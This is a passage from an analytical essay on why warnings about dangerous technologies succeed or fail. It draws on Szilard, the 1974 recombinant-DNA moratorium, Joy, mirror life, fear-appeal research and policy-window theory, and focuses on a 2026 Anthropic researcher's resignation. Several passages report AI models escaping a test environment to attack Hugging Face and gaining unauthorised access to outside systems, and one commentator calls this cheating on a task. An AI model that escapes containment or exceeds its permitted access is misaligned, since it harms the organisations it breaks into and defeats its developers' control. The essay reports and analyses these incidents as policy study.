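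His colleagues' replies did more to answer that doubt. Hubinger and Marks still had jobs to lose, and Hubinger was admitting that his own team had no plan for the problem it existed to solve. Several commentators think these replies, more than the resignation, account for the size of the audience. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found them more shocking than Coxon's posts, and paddo argues that they turned one man's claim into a disclosure. The timing is consistent with this, since the first replies came within hours. But in July roughly 1,400 employees of the leading AI companies, including founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed a letter asking the American government for tools to slow AI development deliberately, and it reached far fewer people. Perhaps a request for tools draws less attention than a named scientist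 agreeing that his employer's product could kill everyone.

Another explanation is that the public had changed. Over the summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Lichtenberg also emphasises growing hostility to data centres. Polls suggest that American opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71 per cent of people opposed having one nearby. Hinton resigned before this anger arose, and Sharma resigned just as it was building. People who resent their electricity bills may be more willing to share a post attacking AI companies, whatever they think about extinction.

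Chance may have played a large part too. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it. Which accounts share a post first can be enough to start a cascade. Critics found that the *Wall Street Journal* had published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and that three accounts concerned with AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. This helped him, but it looks like an ordinary press embargo, as paddo says, and does not make what he wrote less true. A cascade can spread a false claim as easily as a true one, so the 169 million views are no evidence that Coxon was more reliable than Sharma.

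We can't tell these explanations apart from one resignation, and all of them may be partly right. The explanations based on the replies and the public mood fit the evidence best. The shares are the weakest explanation for how many people saw the post, though they help explain why fewer journalists questioned his motives.

### Conduct that fits the warning, and conduct that does not

Amodei gave up little when he told CNN on 13 September that he mostly agreed with Coxon. The day before, he had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", whereas Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban. In paddo's view, the two men agreed about the danger but disagreed about who should control the technology.

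The companies' behaviour gave critics more grounds for criticism. The Next Web paired Amodei's January 2026 warning of a serious challenge to civilisation with Anthropic's decision in February to abandon a commitment to act alone on safety. Two days before Coxon's resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that extreme caution was needed, and he favoured slowing down. Two days later, according to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

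An insider can sincerely warn about a technology while continuing to build it. Anthropic usually defends doing so by arguing that less careful companies would take the lead if it stopped. But an audience cannot tell from the argument alone whether it is sincere or a sales pitch, because the company would keep training models either way. Only actions that require the company to give something up can help the audience tell the difference.

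Both companies had made some sacrifice of this kind. Nolan reports that they took steps to pause training while they investigated the summer's incidents. According to PBS, both also said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails. A pause is a riskier signal than a television interview because it gives rivals time to catch up or pull ahead. But Nolan reports that both companies were said to be working on more powerful models meanwhile, so the pauses seem to have covered only part of their work.

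Such a pause is also harder for outsiders to check than the biologists' moratorium, because a company can profit from a new model without publishing how or when it trained it. According to paddo, Amodei used his September essay to invite evaluators to watch Anthropic's work. That would make the company's conduct easier to check, although Anthropic would still set its own pace.

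## Do specific dangers and limited requests fare better than general alarms?

A specific warning ought to do better than a general alarm, because a recipient who can check a warning has less need to trust the person giving it. A warning can be specific in several ways. The warner may explain, step by step, how the technology would do harm, offer evidence that other people can check, or request something that identifiable people could carry out. The engineer who warned about her firm's batteries did all of this, but people who warn about new technology usually manage only part of it.

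| Warning | Mechanism of harm | Evidence others could check | Request someone could carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard, 1939 | A chain reaction in uranium powers a bomb | Physicists had measured the neutrons that fission releases | Roosevelt could appoint a contact and find ore and money |
| Szilard, 1945 | Using the bomb starts an arms race | Nobody could test a forecast about governments | Truman could hold back the bomb until Japan refused published terms |
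| Berg, 1974 | Altered gut bacteria escape and spread | Biologists could test the bacteria but had not yet shown harm | Biologists could put off two types of experiment |
| Joy, 2000 | Machines or microbes copy themselves out of control | Chemists could argue about nanorobots but had none to test | Nobody had the power to enforce relinquishment |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Several harms appear as questions, without steps | A footnote lists books and papers | Laboratories could stop training for six months |
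| Extinction statement, 2023 | The signatories gave none | The signatories gave none | The signatories proposed no measure |

Szilard's campaign for secrecy shows how a credible mechanism can make a warning more persuasive, because he made much the same request before and after the physics changed. In 1935 he had no workable chain reaction, and his colleagues turned him down. Within months of the discovery of fission, several of them agreed, though the approach of war also helped to persuade them.

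Explaining how the harm would happen helped Joy less than it helped Berg's committee. He described the dangers in at least as much detail but had nobody to carry out his request. A precise request was not enough either. In the 1945 petition, Szilard and his colleagues told one man exactly what conditions to meet before using the bomb, and they failed completely. The pause letter specified a threshold and a length for the pause, and no laboratory complied.

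Berg's request, the petition and the pause letter were all precise, but Berg asked for a small sacrifice and the other two asked for a very large one. These cases therefore cannot show whether biologists complied because they knew exactly what to stop or because they had little to give up. Psychologists have tested parts of this question in experiments.

### Threats paired with an action

In psychology, a fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people into acting. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who received a frightening message with those of people who received a milder one or none.

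The combined effect (*d*) was 0.29, meaning that the difference between the two groups' averages was 0.29 times the spread of individual scores. About 61 per cent of the people who saw the frightening message would score above the comparison group's average, compared with 50 per cent if the message had no effect.

Some messages included an efficacy statement, which assures people that the recommended action works or that they can do it. The table compares these and other kinds of message.

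| Kind of message | Samples | Effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an efficacy statement | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Without one | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommends a one-time action, such as a vaccination | 82 | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommends a repeated action, such as exercise | 166 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| Has one specific target | 182 | 0.30 | 0.22 to 0.39 |
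| Has several unspecific targets | 35 | 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.42 |

Messages assuring people that they could take the recommended action, or that it would work, had about twice the effect of messages without that assurance. Messages recommending a one-time action also had about twice the effect of those recommending a repeated one. But general advice to eat better and exercise more did about as well as advice to do one particular thing. This suggests that people respond to an action they believe will work, whether or not the message describes it precisely.

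In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (−0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24).

Most of these comparisons are between different experiments, and a message about vaccination may differ from one about exercise in many other ways. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, partly addressed this problem with 19 comparisons in which the experimenters themselves added or removed the assurance. Including it had a large effect, about 0.79.

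Their main analysis, which reused many of the studies in the earlier one, separated the two kinds of assurance. Fear appeals that told people the action works had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that did not. Telling people they were capable of the action made no difference (0.29 with, 0.31 without).

### From vaccinations to policy

There are good reasons not to apply these numbers to governments. Four-fifths of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis concerned health, and about half the samples were aged 18 to 22. For environmental topics, which are closer to technology policy, they found an effect of only 0.06. Tannenbaum and colleagues had found 0.24 for environmental and social topics, but the interval ran from 0.02 to 0.45. Their analysis also counted changes in attitude, whereas the later one counted only intentions and behaviour, which may explain part of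 the gap.

Attitudes are easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behaviour. In that experiment, adding a fear appeal did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

Someone who reads about tetanus can also protect themselves with little trouble, whatever anyone else does. The head of an AI laboratory who stops training a model gives up a great deal, and the danger hardly falls if rivals carry on. Someone who asks a laboratory to stop therefore cannot honestly promise that stopping will work without explaining how to get rivals to stop too.

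Recipients of other warnings probably also want a reason to think the requested action would reduce the danger. Berg's committee had an obvious one, since an experiment cannot release a bacterium if nobody performs it. Joy publicly expressed doubts about relinquishment, which gave readers a reason to think it would fail.

### The warning about mirror life

A more recent warning from biologists combines a detailed mechanism with a narrow request. Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would have these reversed. Nobody has made one, but Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to in ten to thirty years.

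In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, included researchers who had long hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most of the group had at first doubted that the risk was serious. Their argument has several steps:

1. A mirror bacterium could feed itself. Common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and these exist in nature and inside animals.
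2. It could get into a body, because ordinary bacteria regularly cross the skin, gut and lungs through small injuries and leaks.
3. The immune system might not clear it. Immune defences recognise molecules partly by their handedness, and in experiments mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that help trigger a response. They also did not reliably produce antibodies.
4. It could persist outdoors, since the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it and many predators might be unable to digest it.

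Mirror bacteria might then spread like an invasive species and kill a large share of plants and animals, including people. The scientists called their analysis "necessarily uncertain", and nobody has seen a mirror infection. But an immunologist can test the third step with mirror proteins alone, and an ecologist can dispute the fourth without settling the others. The group's separate *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria: Feasibility and Risks* contains the detail that specialists would need to do so.

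They recommended against permitting research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and wanted funders to publicly refuse to pay for it. They also wanted to stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. They asked for no new restrictions on work with individual mirror molecules, which might make long-lasting drugs, and wanted most research on synthetic cells to continue. Chemists can make the useful molecules without mirror bacteria, so a funder who agreed would give up little useful research.

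Funders and scientists responded quickly to the warning about mirror life. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders confirmed they would not support work to create it, and that the scientists who gave the warning believed nobody was still pursuing it. Researchers, funders and policymakers also signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research convincingly rules out severe risks, according to Think Global Health. Slides published by the National Academies quote a report from a 2025 conference, where "no one argued" that the potential benefits outweighed the risks.

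On 28 July 2026, the director of NIH announced a US government-wide policy on high-risk biology, according to Salgado (2026) in *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research*. The policy bars federal funding for mirror-life research, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Scientists who break the policy can lose their federal grants and be ineligible for new ones in the life sciences for up to five years.

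The warning probably explains why the policy includes mirror life, but President Trump ordered the policy in 2025 because of concern about gain-of-function research, which gives microbes dangerous new abilities. That concern had grown after Covid-19. Like the NIH guidelines of 1976, the policy does not bind people who use their own money. No government has passed a law against creating mirror life, and scientists disagree about whether a ban is wise at this stage.

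The same policy shows why precise wording matters after a warning succeeds. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that vague wording will make the rules harder to understand. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who also wants stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict. About half of the 40 projects officials had already suspended concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. A biologist can tell more easily whether a project aims to build a mirror bacterium than whether it might make some microbe more harmful.

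Even so, biologists have not settled which of the earlier steps to stop. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, finds that preventing mirror life is proving difficult although almost everyone agrees that nobody should create it. The more than 125 participants at an American workshop focused on how governance could develop alongside the science, rather than on whether the work should ever happen (University of Kent, *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life*, 2025). NTI's *Risky Business* proposes that funders jointly restrict money for high-risk mirror biology, but they would first have to agree on what counts as high-risk.

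### How much evidence is enough?

Nobody can calculate the chance of a mirror plague from past cases, because there have been none. The same is true of extinction caused by AI. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that estimating the probability of such a risk "is not meaningful", because "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." They think policymakers should avoid making commitments based on speculative estimates.

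The surveys of AI researchers give them some support. Changing the wording of a question can double the median estimate, so an official would be unwise to base a budget on it. But the true probability may not be low, and an official who does nothing is also deciding without knowing it.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), the source of the quotations above, argues that waiting for strong evidence can prevent anyone from getting it. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. A good safety record can also mislead, as nine successful flights did before the *Challenger* disaster.

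Casper and colleagues also distrust some of the people who call for more evidence. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used such calls to delay regulation for years. A prominent 2024 article in favour of evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, and five of them, including a vice-president at Meta, had business ties that the article did not disclose. These ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they do not refute its argument.

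Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for instance by banning a use. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, such as by requiring them to register large models, assess risks, admit outside assessors and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen process measures and judged in February 2025 that the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute.

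This is a good answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, because a government can require incident reports without agreeing on the probability of extinction. It also fits the events of 2023, when Biden's order required companies to report on large models and no government stopped anyone from training them. But the historical examples are weaker than they look, because tobacco and fossil fuels were harmful and so cannot show how often a demand for evidence has saved a government from an expensive mistake. Casper and colleagues also call the cost of unnecessary paperwork practically negligible without estimating it.

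The case of mirror life suggests that the evidence people demand depends on what they would have to give up. If a precaution means giving up something worth *C* and would prevent a harm of size *H*, it is worth taking when the probability of the harm is above *C*/*H*. Refusing to fund mirror bacteria means giving up so little that even a very small probability justifies it, so people don't need to agree on the figure. Halting AI development would mean giving up a great deal, so people who agree that extinction would be terrible still argue about whether they can trust any estimate of its probability.

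Researchers can partly make up for the lack of past data by forecasting nearer events. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked forecasters about the technical and economic routes to mirror life and how regulation might change them. Some of these forecasts should be testable long before anyone could build a mirror organism. AI researchers gained similar evidence in 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident showed that developers can lose control of a system, but it falls far short of showing that AI could cause human extinction.

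### What vagueness gains and costs

An advantage of a vague statement is that people can sign it without agreeing on what to do. This mostly helps attract people whom a specific request would restrict, such as the laboratory heads who signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter. Vagueness does not necessarily bring in more signatures overall, since tens of thousands of people signed the pause letter despite its specific request.

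People who sign a general warning can decide what their signature means. Altman could sign the statement and go on training models without breaking any promise. Sunak could cite it to support a summit, and another leader could have cited it to support a national race to build AI first. When campaigners later asked for a ban, they could not point to anything the executives had already agreed to do.

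Casper and colleagues make a similar complaint about the 2024 article on evidence-based policy. The article set out milestones for researchers and policymakers, such as a taxonomy of AI risks. Casper and colleagues found these "extremely easy to agree with" but "unworkably vague", and pointed out that a large database classifying AI risks already existed. Because the milestone was so vague, anyone who wanted to delay could say it was still unmet. One of these critics, David Krueger, had suggested the single-sentence format of the extinction statement. This is consistent with his criticism of the milestones, because they were meant to guide policy, while the statement was meant to open a discussion.

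Scientists can invite wide public discussion of a danger and still make specific requests, as those who warned about mirror life did. They offered detailed recommendations as a starting point for the discussion, so a funder who was already convinced knew what to do. They had an easier task than AI researchers, however, because no company was making money from mirror bacteria.

Jacob Coxon's posts of September 2026 drew the opposite criticism. Forlini complained that he offered no proof and nothing that the public or regulators could easily act on. He did not identify a project to shut down, propose a law or describe an occasion when managers had ignored a danger. When a friend who covers the arts asked Forlini what to do about the coming apocalypse, she could not find an answer in his posts. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and predicted that the resulting fear would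 lead to terrible policy.

The criticism of Coxon's evidence is fair, but the criticism of his request is overstated, because he suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities later in the thread. He did not say who should impose the ban, which models it would cover or what would end it. Another journalist, Ian Krietzberg, objected that Coxon had revealed no company secrets or specific wrongdoing, but an insider warning, unlike whistleblowing, does not have to reveal either.

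Forlini also thought his vagueness might make it easier for other researchers to speak, since they would not have to prove a case against their employers. Several did speak within hours. She thought a more specific post might already have led to some change, but the stalled Senate talks give little support to this, since the senators could not agree that month even on a fairly narrow bill.

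## How much depends on timing?

Little of what Coxon wrote in September 2026 was new, and Szilard's 1939 plan for secrecy wasn't new either. Both messages had persuaded few people a few years earlier. If timing made the difference, insiders should worry more about when to speak than about wording, but this only helps if they can recognise a good moment before it passes.

### Too early to know, too late to change

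In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in England, described what scholars now call the Collingridge dilemma. Genus and Stirling quote his argument in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. People can control a technology early on, but they do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow". In its first year, the battery firm could have changed the seal by altering a drawing, but no cell had burned yet. Ten years later its engineers would have a reliable fire rate, but they would have to visit a million garages to fix the seal.

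On this account, officials reject an early warning for lack of evidence and a late one because of what they would have to give up to act on it. Szilard encountered both responses. In 1935, secrecy would have required only a small number of physicists to give up some publications, but he had no workable chain reaction to show them. By 1945, nobody who knew about the project doubted the physics, and Byrnes was wondering how to explain to Congress the two billion dollars spent on it.

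The biologists of 1974 avoided the dilemma by acting early on weak evidence, an acceptable risk because the halt was easy to undo. NIH began relaxing its rules within three years of issuing them, once the worst fears looked unfounded. Collingridge recommended a similar approach. Genus and Stirling list his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that can be corrected later.

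Control does not always get harder with time, either. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, divides the ability to control a technology into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. A government can build these up while the technology spreads. In 2015 no government had an institute for testing advanced AI models. In June 2026 the American government made Anthropic withdraw two advanced models, even though far more people and businesses depended on AI by then.

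### Problems, proposals and politics

The political scientist John Kingdon offered a different account of timing in 1984, based on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain that he separated policymaking into three streams:

- **Problems:** the conditions that officials are currently worried about, out of a much longer list that they could worry about.
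- **Policies:** the proposals that researchers, civil servants and campaigners circulate and revise, often for years.
- **Politics:** the public mood, elections, pressure from interest groups and the beliefs of whoever is in office.

A policy window is a short period in which officials are paying attention to a problem, a workable proposal exists and they have a motive to adopt it. Most windows close before anyone has used them. Attention can shift to a new problem in days, but a serious proposal takes years to prepare, so people usually have to develop the solution before the problem becomes prominent. Cairney and Zahariadis add that officials may keep paying attention to a problem only if they know a solution exists.

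If Kingdon is right, the same warning can fail for years and then succeed. His theory also predicts that someone who wins attention for a warning but has no proposal will quickly lose that attention. Joy's experience fits this prediction, since he left remedies out of his essay and few people noticed the ones he published afterwards.

Some policy windows open on a schedule, as when a law comes up for renewal. Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, tested how common these are by counting how often members of Canada's federal parliament mentioned six subjects between 1977 and 1992, including acid rain, nuclear power and capital punishment. Monthly mentions of all six rose and fell in regular cycles, which would not be expected if random shocks drove attention. Mentions of each subject also rose with the speech that opens a session of parliament, though the correlations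 were weak (0.12 to 0.22), and total mentions rose in the months around elections. Press coverage clearly led parliamentary mentions only on capital punishment, by two months.

Howlett concluded that routine policy windows are common and random ones are rare. His test favors routine windows more than it appears to, because a parliament that sits to a timetable will discuss almost any subject in a somewhat regular pattern. He also counted mentions of a subject rather than laws passed.

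He found good evidence for one more type, the spillover window, in which attention to one issue creates an opening for a related one. Mentions of Indigenous affairs and of the constitution rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.52. The scientists who warned about mirror life benefited from such a window, because the policy that barred federal funding for it began with concern about gain-of-function research.

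### What accidents do

Kingdon thought that a disaster could also open a window. In *After Disaster*, Birkland examined this idea by studying earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His definition of a potential focusing event is narrower than Kingdon's. The event must be sudden and rare, do harm or suggest that greater harm is possible, affect a particular place or group, and become known to officials and the public at the same time.

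Birkland (2019) argues in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that a focusing event, such as a terrorist attack, sets off a rush of competing explanations, and people use it to argue for what they already wanted. This largely reverses Birkland's original view that such an event narrows the debate by exposing the cause of the problem. Weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, much of which the political right had wanted for years. The commission that investigated the attacks began more than a year after they happened.

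He also doubts that the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, in which a reactor partly melted down, killed American nuclear power. Political scientists had found that the industry's prospects collapsed around 1974. The accident did no visible damage, and industry representatives told Congress that it proved their backup systems worked. Oil companies could not make a similar claim after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, when television showed birds covered in oil.

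According to Signé's (2026) review, *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, whether an event leads to change depends on how interested the public already was, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to use it. Insiders who warn of a danger are therefore likely to be heard after an accident, but a new rule may not follow. Opponents of a rule have an easier task because they only need to delay it until attention fades.

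### Szilard's two refusals and one success

Szilard's proposals of 1935 and 1939 can't isolate timing, because the discovery of fission changed the evidence as well as the moment.

A better comparison is between April 1939, when Joliot refused to withhold papers on fission, and 1940, when journal editors agreed to do so within weeks. The main argument for secrecy had hardly changed, but Germany had invaded France, and Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. His remark is unusually good evidence that timing mattered because he made it at the time rather than in a memoir. The comparison is still imperfect, since Breit sat on an official American committee, whereas the French had associated the earlier proposal with two refugees.

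Kingdon's account also helps explain why the letter to Roosevelt led to so little before the British estimate of 1941. Kingdon counted feasibility and cost among the tests a proposal must pass, and until the estimate arrived, officials doubted that a bomb would pass them.

### The spring of 2000

Joy's warning came at a bad time, though he could hardly have known how bad. In January 2000 President Bill Clinton had announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative and asked Congress to nearly double federal spending on the field, so officials were defending a new programme when Joy asked them to consider giving up part of it. The Nasdaq, a stock index dominated by technology companies, peaked on 10 March, three days before Markoff's report on the essay, and had lost about a third of its value by mid-April.

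The budget request is a problem for Collingridge's account because a technology can gain defenders before it exists. Nanotechnology was at an early stage, and nobody had built the machines Joy feared, so it should have been easy to control. But officials, universities and companies had already committed themselves to the funding.

The crash's effect is much harder to determine. It may have drawn attention away from distant dangers towards immediate losses, or it may equally have made readers more willing to doubt people who promised technological miracles. If a government had adopted relinquishment in 2001, historians could have credited the crash with discrediting the enthusiasts. Since the crash could be used to explain either outcome, it does not explain why Joy failed.

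No other date is obviously better either. Drexler published his chapter on the dangers in 1986, before there was a federal programme to defend, and no government restrained the research then either. By 2003, press coverage had grown and Congress was writing a law on nanotechnology. The timing was close to ideal, but there was still no version of relinquishment that a committee could vote on.

### The same warning about AI at three moments

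Warnings that machines might escape human control are almost as old as computers. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, gave one in 1951. In 2014 Stuart Russell joined Stephen Hawking and two other physicists in a newspaper article warning that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks. Russell's message and standing had changed little by the time he signed the 2023 statements, but no government had responded in 2014 with anything like the Bletchley summit.

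The surveys of AI researchers also suggest that timing matters. The median estimate of the risk hardly changed between summer 2022, before ChatGPT, and the larger survey a year later, but by then officials had started to listen.

ChatGPT let millions of people, including ministers, see for themselves what the researchers were talking about. It did no sudden harm, so it was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense. Kingdon's other two conditions also held in 2023, at least for modest measures. Policy researchers had spent years working out how companies might report on large models, and Sunak's government wanted to lead on AI. Governments took up the testing and the reporting. They did not adopt the pause, as Collingridge would have expected, since the companies had far more to lose from one than in 2014.

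The third moment came after the incidents of summer 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face reported an unusually automated attack on its systems, and went to the police before it knew who was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack after leaving a test environment during an evaluation of their hacking ability. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that observers considered this the first real case of AI escaping its developers' control, and that many called it a "warning shot". The immediate damage was limited. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, and the two companies' announcements came about a week apart.

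Birkland's work suggests that the second disclosure mattered because people can dismiss one accident as a fluke, but two close together look like a trend. His caution about ambiguity also applies. Within a day of OpenAI's announcement, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quoted the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who denied that the agent had gone rogue and said it had cheated on a task it had been set. As with Three Mile Island, there were no pictures of victims to settle the argument.

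Journalists connected these events to Coxon's resignation as soon as he announced it. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, recalled the disclosures and the fear of models going rogue that followed them. Hajdari (2026), in *'A gamble with our lives'*, presented his exit as following a summer of "containment failures". Coxon made the connection himself, writing that the incidents had made agreements between American laboratories to slow down "more viable".

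Journalists putting two stories side by side does not prove that one caused the other. Coxon's posts came seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and the AI company employees' letter, published in the month of the breach, had drawn far less notice. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points to both the public's growing hostility to AI and a year of rapid progress in AI capabilities. It also notes that Hinton and Elon Musk had put the risk at 10 or 20 per cent well before. The incidents probably did more to make Coxon believable than to bring him readers.

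They also gave politicians a reason to act before he spoke. On 3 September, five days before the posts, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced development until a new regulator set safety rules. Hajdari reports that offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. Campaigners therefore had a proposal ready when the attention came, but few in Congress would accept it.

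Signé describes a refinement of Kingdon's theory that separates two windows, one for getting an issue onto the agenda and another for reaching a decision. The Senate passed through the first window in September but not the second. He also cites Schiff's finding that social media attention to AI influenced Congress when people discussed the economy but not when they discussed ethics. If that still holds, a viral post about extinction is unlikely to influence legislators.

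On 29 September, the day that reporters described the Senate talks as stalled, six companies signed their voluntary accord with Trump. The accord was easy to adopt because it needed no vote. Birkland and a colleague had found a similar pattern in the response to the 1999 school shooting at Columbine. People blamed guns, video games, parents and much else, but Congress stuck to measures that were easy to adopt, such as money for school security.

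### What a warner can see in advance

Birkland calls his own theory and Kingdon's "entirely retrodictive", meaning that they explain events only after the fact. He suggests watching for about two years before deciding whether an event focused attention. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, report a related criticism, that researchers who use Kingdon's framework often fail to define or measure its main concepts consistently. If researchers decide whether a policy window was open by checking whether the policy passed, they can make the framework fit any case, but they can't use it to predict what will happen.

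Some of the conditions are still visible when a warning is given. The table applies them to two warners, using only what was public when each spoke.

| What a warner could check | Joy, March 2000 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the public already uneasy? | Hardly; the popular press had mentioned nanotechnology 183 times in 1999 | Yes; at least 71 per cent of Americans opposed having a data centre nearby |
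| Had a recent event suggested the danger? | No | Yes, two companies' disclosures |
| Was a proposal ready for officials to adopt? | No | Yes, but senators were still negotiating the moderate one |
| What had the government committed itself to? | Expanding the research | Staying ahead of China |
| What was on the calendar? | A budget that would fund the field | A congressional election in eight weeks |

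A careful observer could have used the right-hand column to predict, correctly, that Coxon would get a great deal of attention but no new law before the election. The same observer would have predicted from the middle column that Joy would get neither attention nor action. That would have been right about action but wrong about attention, because Joy's reputation won him a large audience at an unpromising time. The conditions seem more useful for predicting action than attention. But these two cases are a weak test because they were chosen with the results already known, and a fair test would need forecasts written down beforehand.

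The government's commitments also depend only partly on timing. Roosevelt in 1939 and Clinton in 2000 were each pursuing other aims when they heard a warning. Szilard's request suited Roosevelt's aims, but Joy's did not suit Clinton's.

Nobody could have predicted when fission would be discovered or when OpenAI's agents would escape. But a warner can find out when budgets, elections and renewals are due, and can write a proposal before the surprise comes. Szilard had had a plan for secrecy for almost four years when news of fission reached New York, and within weeks he had proposed it to physicists there and in Paris.

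## Whose interests decide whether a warning is acted on?

A warning can offer its listener something or ask for a sacrifice. Szilard's 1939 letter warned Roosevelt of a danger and offered him a weapon, but in 1945 Szilard asked Truman's government to hold back a weapon it had already paid for. The table compares the main requests by who would have lost out if they were granted and who could have made others comply.

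| Request | Who would have paid | Who could have enforced it |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard's secrecy plan, 1939–40 | Physicists, through delayed publication | Journal editors, once they had agreed |
| Letter to Roosevelt, 1939 | The government, very little at first | Roosevelt |
| Petition to Truman, 1945 | Officials who expected the bomb to end the war and impress the Russians | Truman |
| Berg's moratorium, 1974 | Molecular biologists, including those who asked for it | The agencies that funded them |
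| Joy's relinquishment, 2000 | Companies, researchers and patients, permanently | Nobody |
| Pause letter, 2023 | A few AI companies and their investors | Governments, if they had passed a law |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Nobody in particular | It contained nothing to enforce |

A request seems to fail most reliably when the people who would lose something by granting it also decide whether to grant it. Truman could have granted the petition with a single order, so a means of enforcement is not enough. Requests that require a sacrifice can still succeed. Berg's biologists gave up months of research, but the loss was temporary and they kept control of their field. In 1946 the Army wanted to keep the atomic programme but lost it because Congress made the decision.

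Interests are easy to identify after the event, though. Szilard could say that he was defending America's interests in 1945, because an arms race would have done the country great harm. Byrnes disagreed with him about what the Russians would do. People judge their interests partly by what they believe about the danger, and a warner is trying to change those beliefs.

### "A rival will build it anyway"

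People who are asked to stop developing a risky technology often reply that a rival would carry on, so stopping would lose them the technology without removing the danger. An invented example shows when this reasoning works. Companies A and B can each build a risky product or pause. Their customers will spend 10 in total. The companies split this equally if they make the same choice, but if only one builds, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. Each project also creates a risk of an accident, with an expected cost of 3 to each company.

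| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −2, B gets 6 |
| **A builds** | A gets 6, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

If B pauses, A gets 6 by building and 5 by pausing. If B builds, A gets −1 by building and −2 by pausing. Whatever B does, A does better by building, and B is in the same position. Both build and get −1 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither company is reckless or misinformed, so a warner could convince both of the danger without changing what either does.

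The result depends on the numbers. The next table gives A's payoffs under the original assumptions and three alternatives.

| Assumption | B pauses, A pauses | B pauses, A builds | B builds, A pauses | B builds, A builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 6 | −2 | −1 |
| Inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a builder, who then pays a fine of 4 | 5 | 4 | −2 | −3 |
| Each project costs both companies 5 instead of 3 | 5 | 4 | −4 | −5 |
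| The first project costs both companies 5, and a second adds nothing | 5 | 4 | −4 | 0 |

With the inspectors, pausing is better whatever B does. The expected fine is 2 but only needs to be above 1, so the same fine would still work if inspectors caught just over a quarter of builders. Without inspectors, even a very large fine wouldn't work because nobody would have to pay it.

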